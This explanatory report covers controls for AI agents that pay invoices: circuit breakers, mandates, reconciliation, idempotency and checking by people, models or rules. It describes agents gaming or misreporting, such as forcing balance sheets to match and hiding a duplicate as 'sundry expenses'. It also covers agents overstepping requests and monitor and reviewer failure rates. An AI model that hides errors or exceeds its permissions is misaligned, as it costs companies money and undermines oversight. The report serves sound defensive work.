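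Several of OWASP's ten guidelines for ASI08, which Velida quotes, support the design argued for here. OWASP recommends quotas, caps on progress, and circuit breakers between the planner, which decides what to do, and the executor, which does it. It also recommends an external policy engine (separate software that checks actions against fixed rules) and automatic throttling when commands spread unusually fast. OWASP advises companies to replay the last week's agent actions in an isolated copy of their systems before relaxing their rules, to see whether those actions would cause a cascade.

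If the only circuit breaker for payments sits between the planner and the executor, it is one step too early. The planner may order a single payment, and the executor may then send it three times because the connection keeps timing out, but the breaker would register only one approved action. OWASP's guidelines also give no numbers, so two companies could both follow them with limits of £200,000 and £20 million.

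Payment companies have begun to build limits into the agent's permission to pay. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google published in September 2025, a customer signs a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy. If the customer won't be present at the purchase, the mandate can include conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the same month, gives the agent a payment token that works only for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Both protocols set the limit outside the agent, and another system can check it before the payment goes through.

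A maximum price alone doesn't prevent duplicate purchases. If a mandate allows purchases of up to £18,400 and the agent uses it five times, each purchase is within the limit. Whoever checks the mandate has to record how much of it the agent has already used, or accept it only once.

These protocols are mainly for shopping, but the idea would suit the invoice process well. When the purchasing manager orders the brackets, they could sign a mandate for one payment of up to £18,400 to Marlow Fixings, at the account number the supplier has confirmed by phone. The breaker would then refuse both a second payment and the payment to Marlow Fittings, which every limit on amount or speed lets through. The protection depends on a person signing the mandate before the agent handles the invoice. If the agent fills in the account number and the manager signs without checking it, the mandate authorises the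 wrong payment.

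## Where should reconciliation sit, and what does it miss?

Reconciliation can find small, steady errors that stay under every circuit breaker's limit, but it misses a mistake that is in both records it compares.

### A small worked ledger

Companies keep their ledgers by double entry, which records each event as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. Leaving out tax, the brackets from Marlow Fixings produce two entries:

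| Event | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The brackets and invoice arrive | Stock, £18,400 | Owed to Marlow Fixings, £18,400 |
| The agent posts the payment | Owed to Marlow Fixings, £18,400 | Bank, £18,400 |

If the agent posted only half of an entry, total debits would no longer equal total credits. But the totals stay equal when the money goes to Marlow Fittings, because the agent posts the same debit and credit whichever firm the bank pays.

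A control total shows whether a batch has changed between systems. If the agent approves payments of £18,400, £2,150 and £960, the bank should confirm three payments totalling £21,510. Some companies also add up the payees' account numbers. The sum has no meaning, but it normally changes if one account replaces another. To catch the payment to Marlow Fittings this way, the company must calculate the expected sum from a list of accounts that the agent didn't choose.

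Three-way matching compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice before the company pays. If the company ordered 4,000 brackets at £4.60 each but the warehouse counted only 3,800, the company owes £17,480, not the £18,400 on the invoice. This check doesn't cover the supplier's bank account.

After the payments, the company compares its ledger with the bank's statement:

| Item | Ledger | Bank statement | Explanation |
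|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow Fixings | £18,400 to account ending 2083 | £18,400 to account ending 4471 | Wrong account |
| Oakdale Packaging | £2,150 | £2,150, twice | Duplicate payment |
| Harrow Freight | £960 | Nothing | The payment leaves on Thursday |
| Bank fee | Nothing | £15 | Missing ledger entry |

The ledger shows £21,510 going out and the bank shows £22,715. The difference of £1,205 is the duplicate plus the fee, minus the payment that hasn't left yet. The largest error, an £18,400 payment to the wrong firm, doesn't affect the difference because the amount is right. The company therefore has to compare the records line by line, including the account numbers.

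### An overpayment too small to trip a limit

Suppose a parts wholesaler sends the company 200 invoices a day, averaging £500 each at purchase order prices. The company's agreement to pay a 5% fuel surcharge ended in June, but the invoices still include it, and the agent accepts any invoice within 5% of the order price. The company now pays £105,000 a day instead of £100,000. Payments are £25 too high on average, but each matches its approved invoice exactly and the day's total is well under the £200,000 limit, so no circuit breaker trips.

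Comparing the ledger with the bank statement or the wholesaler's statement doesn't reveal the error, because all three show £105,000. The company has to compare its payments with the value of the goods it received, at the agreed prices.

Reconciliation should also compare totals, because they make a small but consistent error easier to see. Suppose ordinary differences, such as rounding and changes in delivery charges, are typically about £10 an invoice and go in either direction. Over a day's 200 invoices they mostly cancel out, leaving a difference of about £10 × √200, or £141. The surcharge always goes the same way, so it adds up to £5,000, about 35 times as much. After 20 working days, the surcharge has cost £100,000, while the ordinary differences typically come to about £630.

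### How often should the company reconcile?

Suppose each reconciliation costs c, mostly in staff time, and the company runs one every T days. The runs cost c/T a day. Errors arrive at a rate of k a day, and each loses v a day until a run finds it. An error is equally likely to arrive at any time between two runs, so it lasts T/2 days on average and loses vT/2. The total cost per day is:

c/T + kvT/2

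A shorter interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + kv/2, equals zero, which gives:

T = √(2c/(kv))

If each run costs £50, one error occurs every five days (k = 0.2) and each error costs £1,000 a day, T is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 days, or about 17 hours.

| Interval | Cost of runs per day | Expected loss per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
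| 1 hour | £1,200 | £4 | £1,204 |
| 17 hours | £71 | £71 | £141 |
| 1 day | £50 | £100 | £150 |
| 1 week | £7 | £700 | £707 |

Reconciling daily costs only about 6% more than reconciling at the ideal interval, so the company doesn't need precise estimates of k and v. Reconciling weekly costs five times as much as the ideal. If software cut the cost of a run from £50 to 50p, the ideal interval would fall to 1.7 hours, but running more often than the bank supplies new records would be pointless.

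The formula assumes that an error causes losses at a steady rate, as when a wrong account number diverts one payment after another. With a single misdirected payment, the whole loss occurs when the payment becomes final, so when reconciliation runs can matter more than how often it runs.

Suppose the agent submits payments on Monday that will leave on Wednesday, and the company can cancel them until the end of Tuesday. A reconciliation run on Wednesday morning finds the £18,400 error too late, but one on Tuesday afternoon leaves time to cancel the payment. The Tuesday run can't use the bank statement, which lists only completed payments, so it has to compare the bank's list of pending payments with the purchase orders and the account numbers that suppliers have confirmed. Adding this run every working day costs about £12,500 a year, so it pays for itself if it stops one otherwise unrecoverable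 payment of £18,400 every 17 months.

Instant payments leave no time to cancel, so the company has to make the comparison before the instruction reaches the bank, alongside its other payment controls.

### When both records contain the mistake

Suppose the agent misreads an invoice for £18,400 as £81,400, pays that amount and posts it to the ledger. The ledger and the bank statement now agree because both amounts came from the agent, even though different organisations keep the two records.

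Reconciliation works only if the two records are independent, meaning that no single mistake can put the same false value in both and the agent cannot change either one to match the other. If the agent can edit the ledger and is told to clear every difference, it might post the second £2,150 payment to Oakdale as "sundry expenses". The balances would then match, and nobody would ask Oakdale for the money back. The agent should therefore only propose corrections, as Churchill recommends, and the reconciliation program should have read-only access to both records.

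A lack of independence between the records can cost far more than a poor choice of interval. Suppose 10% of the errors in the earlier example, or about seven a year, enter both records. If nothing else exposes them and each continues to lose £1,000 a day, they cost about £1.3 million in the first year, and reconciling more often would not reduce that loss. The reconciliation runs and all the errors they can find cost about £50,000 together.

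An event can also be missing from both records. If the agent never opens an invoice, neither the ledger nor the bank statement will include it. Suppliers' monthly statements would show the unpaid invoice, and also that Marlow Fixings never received its £18,400. But comparing the ledger with those statements would miss the wholesaler's surcharge, because the wholesaler made that mistake itself. The company therefore also needs to compare the ledger with its own orders and deliveries.

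### How Synapse lost track of customers' money

Synapse Financial Technologies, an American company, used ordinary software, not AI agents, to connect about 100 financial apps to the banks that held their customers' money. The banks pooled this money in shared accounts, and Synapse was responsible for recording how much belonged to each customer and where it was. A deposit could go into one bank while a withdrawal from the same app came out of another. McWilliams (2024), the trustee who took over the bankrupt company, wrote in the *Amended Chapter 11 Trustee's Initial Status Report* that this arrangement made reconciliation "both essential and difficult".

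By September 2023, Synapse and one of the banks, Evolve, both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should, according to the *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025) filed against Synapse by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. They blamed each other and never settled the dispute. In October, Synapse began moving customers' money from Evolve to other banks through a subsidiary. The transfers eventually totaled about $650 million and must have made the original shortfall harder to trace.

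Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A planned $9.7 million sale depended on a settlement with Evolve and fell through. On 11 May, Evolve lost access to Synapse's online record of balances and stopped receiving its daily ledger reports. Evolve and another bank, Lineage, froze their customers' accounts. Synapse dismissed its remaining staff on 24 May. Evolve found the ledger hard to interpret without them, and the trustee had no money to hire forensic accountants.

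In June the banks reported holding about $180 million, while the remaining balances on the ledger totaled about $265 million. The $85 million gap was nearly a third of the ledger total. The CFPB's complaint gives a later estimate of $60–90 million, and PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* reports one of $65–95 million. According to PYMNTS, the trustee lacked the resources to determine the exact amount or cause.

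AMG, another of the banks, asked the apps to confirm the customer balances on Synapse's ledger, and nearly all of them did. This agreement couldn't show that the banks held the money, because both sets of records concerned how much belonged to each customer. Evolve and Lineage later rebuilt balances from their own records, information from the trustee, and records from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve's records were valuable because they didn't come from Synapse.

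Customers couldn't use their debit cards, withdraw money or receive their wages. Some waited more than eight months. According to the CFPB, people reported that they couldn't afford food or rent, and many still hadn't received their full balances more than a year later. In September 2025, a court entered a final judgment against Synapse with a $1 penalty. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* explains that the penalty was meant to give victims access to the regulator's compensation fund. Lineage agreed to a consent order with the FDIC in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

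Synapse's first gap came to light about eight months before the freeze, but nobody explained it and money kept moving, so the failure was not simply one of detection. The invoice company could avoid this by letting an unexplained difference trip its circuit breaker. For example, if it can't explain a difference with a supplier within two days, it would stop paying that supplier until it can. It should also keep its ledger in a form its own staff can read without the agent developer's help.

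### Can AI models close the books?

Closing the books means reconciling a company's accounts and settling its balances at the end of a period. In 2025, the research group Penrose tested whether AI models could do this month after month, using a year of real data from a software company. The test, AccountingBench, compared the models' balances with those of human accountants. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountants' balances after the first month, but were later off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. A summary from one of the test's makers, reproduced on frontpage, says Claude 4 and Grok 4 were the models that started well.

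An error of 1% a month would add up to only 12% over a year, so the models must have made larger errors in later months. They sometimes recorded transactions before working out what the source data meant, then struggled to correct the entries. As old errors accumulated, the models stopped correcting them and made new ones. Each month started from the previous month's balances, so errors in those balances carried over.

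A model that forces the balances to match is more dangerous than one that gives up, because it hides the difference that giving up would leave visible. *FinBalance*, a 2026 benchmark, offers a way to catch this by comparing the balance sheet that a model states with one that a fixed program rebuilds from the model's own entries. It found a gap between the two across six models, and the best model got its balance sheet exactly right on 46% of the 710 records. The gap doesn't prove that any model forced a match, since a model may have added up wrongly. But it is a good reason to calculate balances from the entries with a program and never accept a total that the agent wrote.

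Models from mid-2026 were still inconsistent at accounting work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested nine models on 160 tasks, including reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. When models attempted each task eight times, none completed more than 21.5% of the tasks in at least one attempt, and none completed more than 2.6% in all eight. Newer models have appeared since, but a company can't assume they are consistent enough to reconcile accounts alone.

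Simple programs are better suited to much of this work. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the records of simulated Brazilian companies. A fixed program could detect some of these errors, such as duplicate postings, forged control totals and unbalanced entries. It caught them in 28 of 30 companies (93%), while the better of two agents caught 58%. The agents could run the same program at any time, and their instructions mentioned it, but in about 40% of attempts they used all 60 of their tool calls without reporting anything.

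A flaw in the test let the agents read a file that named the types of planted error. Theodoro and Theodoro therefore treat the results as exploratory, but the flaw should have helped the agents, so it can't easily explain why they did worse. The invoice company should run its reconciliation program on a fixed schedule, without relying on the agent to start it.

### Why sending a missing payment again can pay twice

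Repairing one error can create another. Suppose the ledger shows a payment to Oakdale that the bank has no record of. As with a timeout, the payment instruction may have been lost or only delayed. If it was delayed, resending it pays Oakdale twice.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem when there is no known limit on the delay. An agent that sees no payment can't tell whether the instruction has disappeared or will arrive tomorrow. If it resends after an hour in the first case, it will also resend after an hour in the second. The original then arrives and the company pays twice.

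Experiments with six leading models fit this argument. When a request had gone through but its confirmation was lost, the models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before resending. When the original request was still on its way, they created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Being able to check sometimes led to more duplicates. Models duplicated about 30% of requests to services that let them look up the result but didn't recognise repeated requests, compared with 13% for services with no lookup, where they mostly asked a person for help.

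Waiting before the check works if the company knows the maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes avoided duplicates and completed the task in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour raised this share only to 84%. When the software automatically attached idempotency keys, the share rose to 94% with almost no waiting.

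The company should therefore resend a missing payment only with its original key. This works only if the bank still has the key when the repeat arrives. If the bank deletes keys after 24 hours and the company reconciles once a day, the repeat may arrive just after the key has been deleted. In that case, before sending another payment, the company should ask the bank to confirm that it has cancelled the original.

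### How restoring an agent repeats a payment

Suppose the company's software saves the agent's state at 10:00. The agent pays Marlow Fixings at 10:05 and crashes at 10:07. When the software restores the 10:00 state, the invoice appears unpaid, so the agent pays it again. Wang and colleagues report that agents can repeat payments this way in current systems for saving and restoring state.

The restored agent may also regain a permission it has already used, as *Always-On Agents* points out. If a manager approved one payment of £18,400 at 9:55, the approval appears unused when the agent restarts. The company should record used approvals, as well as completed payments, outside the agent's saved state.

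The software should write the intended payment and its key to that record before sending the instruction, then add the bank's confirmation when it arrives. If it waited for the confirmation before recording anything, a crash in between could leave a real payment with no record. After a crash, an entry without a confirmation means the payment may or may not have gone through. The software can safely resend the instruction with the same key if the bank still recognises that key.

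*Agent libOS* (2026) makes the related point that a local log cannot by itself guarantee that outside actions happen only once. A system also needs a mechanism that covers the outside service, such as one that recognizes repeated requests. Before the restored agent sends anything new, the company should reconcile its payment log with the bank's records.

### Compensation and transactions

If the payment went to the wrong firm, resending it doesn't help, and the company must compensate for the error in its ledger. It debits "Recoverable from Marlow Fittings" and credits "Owed to Marlow Fixings", each by £18,400. The ledger then shows both the debt the company still owes and the money it hopes to recover.

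This approach is similar to a saga in database design, which divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action. In the invoice process, a reversing entry would compensate for a ledger posting, and a refund request would compensate for a payment. The reversing entry is more dependable because the company controls its own ledger, whereas a refund depends on Marlow Fittings returning the money. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that a compensating action can itself fail and may not reverse every consequence. Even a full refund wouldn't ensure that Marlow Fixings was paid on time.

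According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), compensation is harder when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's actions may require changes to another's. For example, a second agent might see the £18,400 debt marked as settled and order more brackets on credit. Reversing the first agent's ledger entry could then take the company over its credit limit with Marlow Fixings.

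The company should also define the compensating action for each type of payment in advance and have a program copy the details from the payment log. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to find the right action and fill in its details. An agent that has confused the two Marlow firms once could do so again and ask Marlow Fixings for a refund.

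Some recent systems try to prevent the need for compensation by treating an agent's work like a database transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a series of agent actions. Their effects spread to other systems only after validation, and if validation fails, the system reverses or compensates for them. A related system called Atomix can hold back irreversible actions, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery*. Agent libOS records how reversible each action is and keeps evidence for reconciliation, but it doesn't compensate automatically.

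Holding a payment until after validation is the most useful of these features for the invoice company, because it can't reliably reverse a payment. But validation, like reconciliation, needs independent information.

*Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back an agent's state or actions. It recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If the company discovered a false account number in its supplier file, these links would let it immediately list every payment that had used the number, instead of searching through payments one by one while more money went to the wrong account.

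## Should a person, another model or a fixed rule do the checking?

Reconciliation, circuit breakers and approval screens depend on comparing what the agent did with what it should have done. A person, a second AI model or a fixed rule can make that comparison.

| | Person | Second model | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can see | The documents, plus whatever experience or a phone call adds | Any text it receives, such as contracts and e-mails | Only the fields and lists that someone has specified |
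| Time per item | Minutes | Seconds | Milliseconds |
| Cost of 10,000 checks | £10,000 | £100 | Almost nothing |
| How it usually fails | Approves by habit | Makes the same mistake as the agent | Passes whatever no rule covers |

The costs are illustrative. They are based on a clerk who earns £24 an hour and spends two and a half minutes on each item, and on a model that costs 1p per call.

### How many errors can people catch?

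Suppose a large firm's agents prepare 10,000 items a day and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. Reviewing every item at two and a half minutes each takes 417 hours, or about 60 people working seven hours each. Each reviewer sees about 168 items, one or two of them faulty. A reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, so careless reviewing is hard to notice.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and changed one request in each session into a clearly dangerous command.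 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that screened the same commands blocked 89%.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had no project of their own to lose, so people may be more careful at work. People and models can also make correlated errors. Testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the model missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% with the model alone to 89.6%.

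*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve requests because of fatigue and pressure to deliver, as well as habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A clerk has the same difficulty if the approval screen shows an account number but not the one the supplier confirmed.

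People did better in a shorter experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group decided only on the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven, and blocked 53.9%. So people didn't get better at refusing unwanted actions when these made up 70% of the requests instead of 39%.

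A third group wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of unwanted actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions to the same hurried people, and they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions the system asked about. Some of these approvals may reflect real preferences, since most people in every group were happy for the agent to phone the airport.

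Users pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected many plans as a matter of taste, but they evidently considered them. This is a reason to have the purchasing manager sign a mandate when ordering the brackets, rather than have someone click "approve" for each payment.

### A trader and 711 warnings

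On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader checked the size in one field on the screen, but a price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

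A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, also investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2024) lists 65 of the warnings as hard blocks, which no trader could override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. The warning about the order's total size showed only that the total was unavailable because market data was missing. The hard blocks removed $248 billion of orders. A last box showed the remaining $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

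An algorithm began selling the shares in small portions. Further automatic controls rejected or suspended another $170 billion of orders, so fixed rules stopped about 94% of the original amount. Two monitoring teams failed to warn the trader. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out most of the suspension alerts, and the team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

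The trader found the error in a separate risk system, which showed a rapidly growing negative position when it should have been positive. By the time the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after it began, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. The firm lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total. The warnings had failed and the automatic controls had let the error through, but a person who knew what position to expect still caught it by checking an independent record.

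A hard limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but London had none. The New York limit was $4 billion, almost 70 times the intended trade, so even a loose limit would have been enough.

Other limits existed but were too loose. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the firm had raised the threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, and it did not review the change until after the incident. The PRA also found that the firm had tested each system separately, without following an order through all of them. If a fixed rule does the checking, someone still has to check that its limit makes sense and that it covers every route to the market.

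### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model doesn't tire, but it helps only when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and finds that models used as judges favour models similar to themselves.

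Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one statement relates to another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are worth:

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they agreed unanimously they were right 90.9% of the time. Human annotators also disagreed about many of these items, so the models should do better on a clearly printed invoice.

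Studies differ on whether a panel is more accurate than its best member. Kohli's panel was not, by any meaningful margin. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel that checked online product data outperformed each of its 21 judges, although their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a judge from a new family added more than a new prompt for an existing judge.

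Accuracy can matter more than the choice of family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the agent accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. With a correlation of 0.36, the average within families in one of their tests, 2.9% of false claims are accepted by both models. Choosing a checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 2.2%. Choosing one from the same family that accepts half as many false claims lowers it to 1.9%. In their experiments, changing families slightly reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted with one method of reading the models' judgements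 and slightly increased it with another.

Telling the checker to be sceptical doesn't give it the missing facts. Singh and Pawar asked models to find suspicious figures in the first agent's output, without access to the sources. The weakest model caught 51% and the strongest 87%. The models caught 71–98% of the false percentages but only 49–86% of the false dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high can still look reasonable. A program that compared the figures with reference data intervened 266 times and rejected a correct figure only once. Likewise, a sceptical model can't tell whether the account number given for Marlow Fittings is correct without the one the supplier confirmed. Once the company has that record, a program can compare the two.

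According to Anthropic, the model that checks Claude Code's actions missed 17% of 52 real actions that overstepped the agent's instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations and search results from the checker so that they can't mislead it. As a result, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier or invented it.

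A second model is most useful when the evidence is in ordinary language. For example, it could read the wholesaler's contract and find that the fuel surcharge ended in June, which a rule allowing 5% above the order price would miss. It can also request a missing detail from the agent, as Lin and colleagues' add-on does.

### When a whole team of agents could check

Agents in a team could check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between them.

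With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two. But when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's work on another task.

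In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice harm or try to fix it. The single agents' average advantage fell from 24 points to four after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, which suggests that agents in teams left the overall result to someone else. The link was weaker in the news task.

Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the project manager write a safety specification for every coder. The lead restored testing and repairs, while the specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only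 Anthropic's Claude models, on tasks that involved conflicting goals, so the remedy may work less well against factual mistakes.

Even if the invoice company uses several agents, it should make one checker responsible for the whole payment and let that checker block it. Reviewers who each check one step could all approve the payment to Marlow Fittings, because every step after the third follows correctly from the wrong choice of account.

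### What a fixed rule can settle

A fixed rule is dependable when a record contains the answer. It can check whether a payment exceeds the invoice, whether the company has already paid that invoice, and whether the account is on the supplier's approved list. It treats every item the same way, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result.

A fixed rule can't assess meaning. For example, it can't determine whether an e-mail about new bank details is genuine, or whether a badly worded credit note cancels half of an invoice.

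Rules also become less dependable when a model has to interpret them. Yan built software that applies rules such as "never delete" by having a model label what each tool does. In a simulation, the software failed to block 14% of the tools the rules should have covered. The invoice company's rules should therefore use supplier and account numbers, not the agent's description of a payment as "routine".

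### Everything, exceptions or a sample?

The best argument for having a person approve every consequential step is that people can notice problems nobody wrote a rule for, and can phone the supplier. The evidence against it includes the low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment and cases like the Revlon payment, which three people approved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Human approval can work if only a few actions a day count as consequential, but not if most of the agent's actions do.

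Having people review only the items that an automatic check flags makes better use of their attention. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are faulty, and the check catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. People then review 288 items, nearly a third of them faulty, which takes 12 hours instead of the 417 needed to review all 10,000.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 actions and then becomes less reliable with each one. When the reviewer was sent all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When the reviewer was sent only 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that the result depends on the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, but they refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even at the start, so a shorter queue alone won't make people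 careful.

The main weakness of reviewing only exceptions is that ten of the 100 faulty items never reach the queue, and a valid-looking payment to the wrong supplier could easily be among them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that people may trust automated results too much and gradually lose the skills they need to check them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and watching for low-quality approvals. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often, so a high rate of automatic approval isn't always a sign of neglect.

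A third approach relies on automatic checks and has people examine a random sample of what passes. They can use the sample to estimate how many errors the checks miss, which they cannot do with an exception queue. In the example, 9,712 items pass and ten of them are faulty, so a daily sample of 100 finds one about every ten days. If a new fault made 5% of the passed items wrong, the chance of missing it in a day's sample would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

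Sampling finds errors only after the payment has been made, and it is poor at finding errors that affect few payments. If an error affects only Marlow Fittings, a supplier paid twice a week, a 1% sample takes almost a year on average to include one of those payments. Sampling some payments to every supplier would find the error sooner. When payments are irreversible, sampling can only measure how well another check works. Fixed rules that use independent records have to do most of the checking, with people reviewing the few payments that could cost the most.

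### A checker for each of the six steps

The right checker for each step of the invoice process depends on whether the company can undo the step, how much money is at stake and whether the company can look up the correct answer.

| Step | Can the company undo it? | Where is the right answer? | Who or what checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Yes | The original invoice | A second model reads it separately, and a rule adds up the lines |
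| 2. Match the order | Yes | Order, delivery record and contract | A rule compares quantities and prices, and a model reads unusual terms |
| 3. Choose the account | Yes, until payment | The list of confirmed accounts | A rule checks the supplier number, and a person confirms new details by phone |
| 4. Write the instruction | Yes | The approved invoice and account list | A rule compares every field |
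| 5. Send the payment | Only if the bank can still cancel it | Approved invoices and past payments | A rule checks every payment, and a person reviews large ones and first payments to an account |
| 6. Post to the ledger | Yes | The bank's confirmation | A rule compares the records, and a person investigates differences |

If two checks disagree at any step, the item goes to the exception queue.

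The company can decide which payments count as large by comparing the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. A review pays for itself when the payment is larger than c/(e × r), where c is the cost of the review, e is the share of payments still wrong after the automatic checks, and r is the share of those errors the reviewer catches. With a £1 review, one error in 1,000 payments and a reviewer who catches half of them, the threshold is £2,000. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to about £7,400. These figures assume that the company can't recover a wrong payment.

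A threshold of £10,000 would satisfy both estimates. Because the circuit breaker limits daily payments to £200,000, a clerk would review at most 20 payments of that size a day. The screen should show the account number in the instruction beside the one on the confirmed list, along with the invoice and any mismatch in the payee's name. The company can measure how carefully the clerk reads by occasionally inserting a false payment that the software will never send.

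In the original example, the rule at step 3 would block the payment to Marlow Fittings. If that rule failed, the £18,400 payment would still go to the clerk, who would see two different account numbers.

This arrangement would still fail if the confirmed list were wrong. Suppose a fraudster e-mails new bank details for Marlow Fixings, and the clerk confirms them by calling the number in the same e-mail. Payments to the false account would then pass every later check. The clerk should take the phone number from the original contract.
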